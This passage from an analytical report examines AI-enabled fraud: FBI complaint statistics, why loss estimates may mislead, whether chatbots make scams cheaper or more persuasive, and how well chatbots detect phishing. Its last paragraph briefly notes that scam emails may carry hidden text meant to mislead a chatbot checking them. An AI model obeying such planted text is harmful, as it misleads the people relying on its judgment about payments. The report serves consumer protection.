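A developer may see only part of a scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. A rise in banned accounts could also reflect better detection rather than more misuse, so developers' reports are better evidence of how scammers use chatbots than of how often they do.

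### How much of the money involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts AI-related fraud for the first time. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion. These cases therefore account for about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

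The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI. That includes cloned voices and faked videos, and it could include a fake investment in an AI company, even if the scammer used no AI. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million. Romance and similar confidence scams account for only $19 million and phishing for $10 million, though these are the categories where chatbot-written text is most likely to matter.

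Victims can fail to notice AI as well as wrongly suspect it, and well-written text is harder to recognise as AI than a faked video of a celebrity. Only 803 phishing complaints mentioned AI, while people aged 60 and over alone filed about 48,000 phishing complaints. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because victims can miss AI.

The figure may well be a minimum for losses in scams that used AI, but it could overstate the losses AI caused, because some of those victims would have paid anyway. The FBI notes that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, but only $632 million of that was in cases that mentioned AI. It says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap is equally consistent with most investment scammers not using AI.

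beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The group puts the true cost of online crime in 2025, including unreported crimes, at $148.2 billion, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Each figure is 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure, so the group appears to have assumed that victims report AI scams at the same rate as other online crimes, and the $6.3 billion adds no new evidence about AI.

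Rising totals don't show AI's share either. Losses reported by people aged 60 and over grew by 59% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, but the FBI has no AI figures for earlier years to compare. Some of the changes in the totals seem to reflect changes in record-keeping. Reuters mentions an eightfold jump in phishing complaints from this age group in 2024, shortly before quoting the FBI's view that AI has made phishing much worse. But the FBI's table lists only 2,856 such complaints for 2023, less than 1% of the roughly 300,000 it received from people of all ages that year. Older people are very unlikely to have filed so few, so the 2023 figure was probably far too low.

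### Cheaper fraud or more persuasive fraud

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots mainly help scammers carry out old kinds of fraud faster. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that most of the scammers the company had banned used AI to speed up existing methods, and that simple tasks such as translation made up most of their requests. In the 2024 experiment, the AI saved half an hour per target, but its emails drew no more clicks than the experts' did. Faster fraud can still do a lot of harm, because a scammer who sends ten times as many emails will have ten times as many victims if the same share of readers fall for them.

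The evidence that chatbots make scams more persuasive comes mainly from the romance study, which was small. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, adds that these emails often combine more persuasion techniques than human-written ones and contain fewer obvious mistakes. These findings describe the text of the emails, and combining more techniques doesn't necessarily deceive more people.

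But saving time can also make fraud more persuasive. A scammer who couldn't spend 34 minutes on each target would have sent everyone the same email, and can now tailor it. The experiments compared AI with phishing experts and with university staff who had a few hours of training, but not with what a real scammer would have written without AI. It is much easier for a chatbot to improve on the writing of a scam compound worker who barely knows the language than on an expert's. It could turn his obvious fraud into a believable one, even if it never outperforms the best human scammers. Clumsy language is therefore becoming a less useful warning sign, and email and fraud teams should rely more on who sent a message and what the sender wants.

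### Asking a chatbot whether a message is a scam

People also use chatbots against scammers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimated that they did so up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. If so, scammers were using it at least several hundred thousand times a month. The comparison doesn't show which side gains more, because one request from a scammer can produce a message that goes to thousands of people, and some people who ask for advice have received honest messages.

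The estimate also doesn't show how often the advice is right. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. About four-fifths of the phishing emails came from the researchers' own AI tool, so the 97% may not hold for other kinds of scam. Older models did much worse on the harder set of real messages described earlier.

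The models in the 2024 study caught more phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what its sender intended. Someone checking a message should therefore ask directly whether it could be a scam, and include the sender's address and any earlier messages.

A reassuring answer from a chatbot is not enough to justify a payment, because the first message of a romance scam may contain nothing suspicious, and a scam email may include hidden text meant to mislead the chatbot. Before sending money or a password, the recipient should contact the supposed sender through a number or app they already trust.
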